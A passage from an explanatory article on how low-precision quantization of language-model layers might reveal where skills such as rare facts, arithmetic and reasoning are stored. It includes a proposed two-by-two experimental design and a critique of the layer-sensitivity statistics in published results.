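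The order of the losses partly reflects the tests. Reciting a passage required 48 correct tokens in a row, so a 5 percent chance of changing each token would leave only 9 percent of passages intact. The comparison between open-book and closed-book questions is stronger because it includes the same TriviaQA questions with and without the relevant Wikipedia page. Merullo and colleagues also measured activations directly, which avoids the scoring problem. In one late layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text.

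These results suggest that rare facts and arithmetic rely more on narrowly used directions than logic does. They do not show that arithmetic is memorized, because, as Merullo and colleagues note, the flat directions could also contain a precise mechanism for calculating.

Each direction also spreads across a whole matrix, so it does not correspond to a small set of weights. If int4 errors are independent and equally large, they add the same amount of error along every direction, so the pattern of losses cannot show which directions a skill uses. GPTQ is designed to move error towards directions that matter little on average, so it could harm rare facts more than its average error suggests. However, the curvature study did not test quantization.

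### A two-by-two test

A better experiment would round two components separately and test two skills each time. The table shows two possible outcomes, in points lost, using invented numbers.

| Component rounded | Crossed: skill X | Crossed: skill Y | Parallel: skill X | Parallel: skill Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 18 | 10 | 5 |

In the parallel outcome, X loses twice as much as Y whichever component is rounded, and A does twice as much harm as B to both skills. Two numbers for the skills and two for the components explain everything:

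$$d_{sc} = f_s\, k_c,$$

where $d_{sc}$ is the damage to skill $s$ from rounding component $c$, $f_s$ is the skill's fragility and $k_c$ is the component's influence. Here $f_X = 2$, $f_Y = 1$, $k_A = 10$ and $k_B = 5$. X is simply more fragile than Y, and nothing suggests that the model stores the two separately.

In the crossed outcome, rounding A hurts X more than rounding B does, while rounding B hurts Y more. The formula cannot produce this result, because it implies that the component with more influence would do more harm to both skills. The result supports the view that the skills are stored separately, but doesn't prove it, since A might pass along information that X needs without storing it.

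Comparing the two components on the same skill is more reliable than comparing the gap between X and Y. The same-skill comparison holds even if one test is harder or scored differently, as long as a worse model gets a worse score. In the parallel outcome, the gap between X and Y is 10 points for A and 5 for B, which could look like a special link between A and X.

*Beyond Activation Alignment* reports the closest data on this question, from rounding the layers of Llama 3 8B to 3 bits one at a time and measuring the change in loss on WikiText, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Rounding the last layer increased loss the most on all three, by 131, 109 and 209 percent. Like a super weight, that layer seems necessary for everything the model does.

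The other 31 layers contain many crossed pairs. For example, rounding layer 2 raised the loss on GSM8K by 2.2 percent and lowered it on ARC by 5.1 percent, while rounding layer 17 raised the loss on GSM8K by 0.2 percent and on ARC by 7.8 percent. The correlation between the two rankings of layers (Kendall's τ) was 0.20, so about 40 percent of all pairs of layers are crossed. Two random rankings would give 50 percent, so a crossed pair like this one is not enough to conclude that mathematics is in layer 2 and science in layer 17.

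Noise is a likely cause, since the tests used only 64 samples each and rounding appeared to improve the ARC loss in 24 of the 31 layers. The paper proposes a shared "reasoning subnetwork" because four of the eight most sensitive layers were the same for GSM8K and ARC. One of the four is the last layer, which dominates every test. Without it, three of seven layers match, and an overlap at least that large would occur by chance about 17 percent of the time.

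The paper also reports that the layers most important for perplexity are not the ones most important for mathematics, since τ between the two rankings was −0.08. But noise in either ranking could also produce a correlation this low. Ranking the layers for mathematics twice, with different GSM8K problems each time, would show whether that ranking is reproducible.

A convincing two-by-two test would need further controls, including matched noise. Kaya's refusal tests showed that random errors of the same size can push a model in opposite directions, so a single rounding pattern might harm X through A by chance. Researchers should repeat the test with many random errors, equally large in A and B. If the results usually cross, the components matter and not just the particular errors.

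They should also reverse the experiment by rounding the whole model and then restoring one component to 16 bits. Restoring A should help X more than restoring B does, and restoring B should help Y more. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) ran part of this test. It kept a small set of weights important for a task at 16 bits and nearly doubled GSM8K scores at 2 bits. But the method also helped in general-purpose settings, so the improvement does not show that the protected weights are specific to arithmetic. A stronger test would protect the weights chosen for GSM8K, then those chosen for another task, and score both tasks each time.

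The last control is equal difficulty, which means the questions for X and Y should have similar margins at full precision and answers of similar length. TriviaQA with and without the supporting page would be a good starting point, because the answers are identical and researchers could select questions with similar margins. If feed-forward layers store facts and attention finds them in a text, then on closed-book questions rounding the feed-forward layers should do more harm than rounding attention, and on open-book questions it should do less. If rounding the feed-forward layers did more harm on both, the result would show only that the model depends more on those layers.
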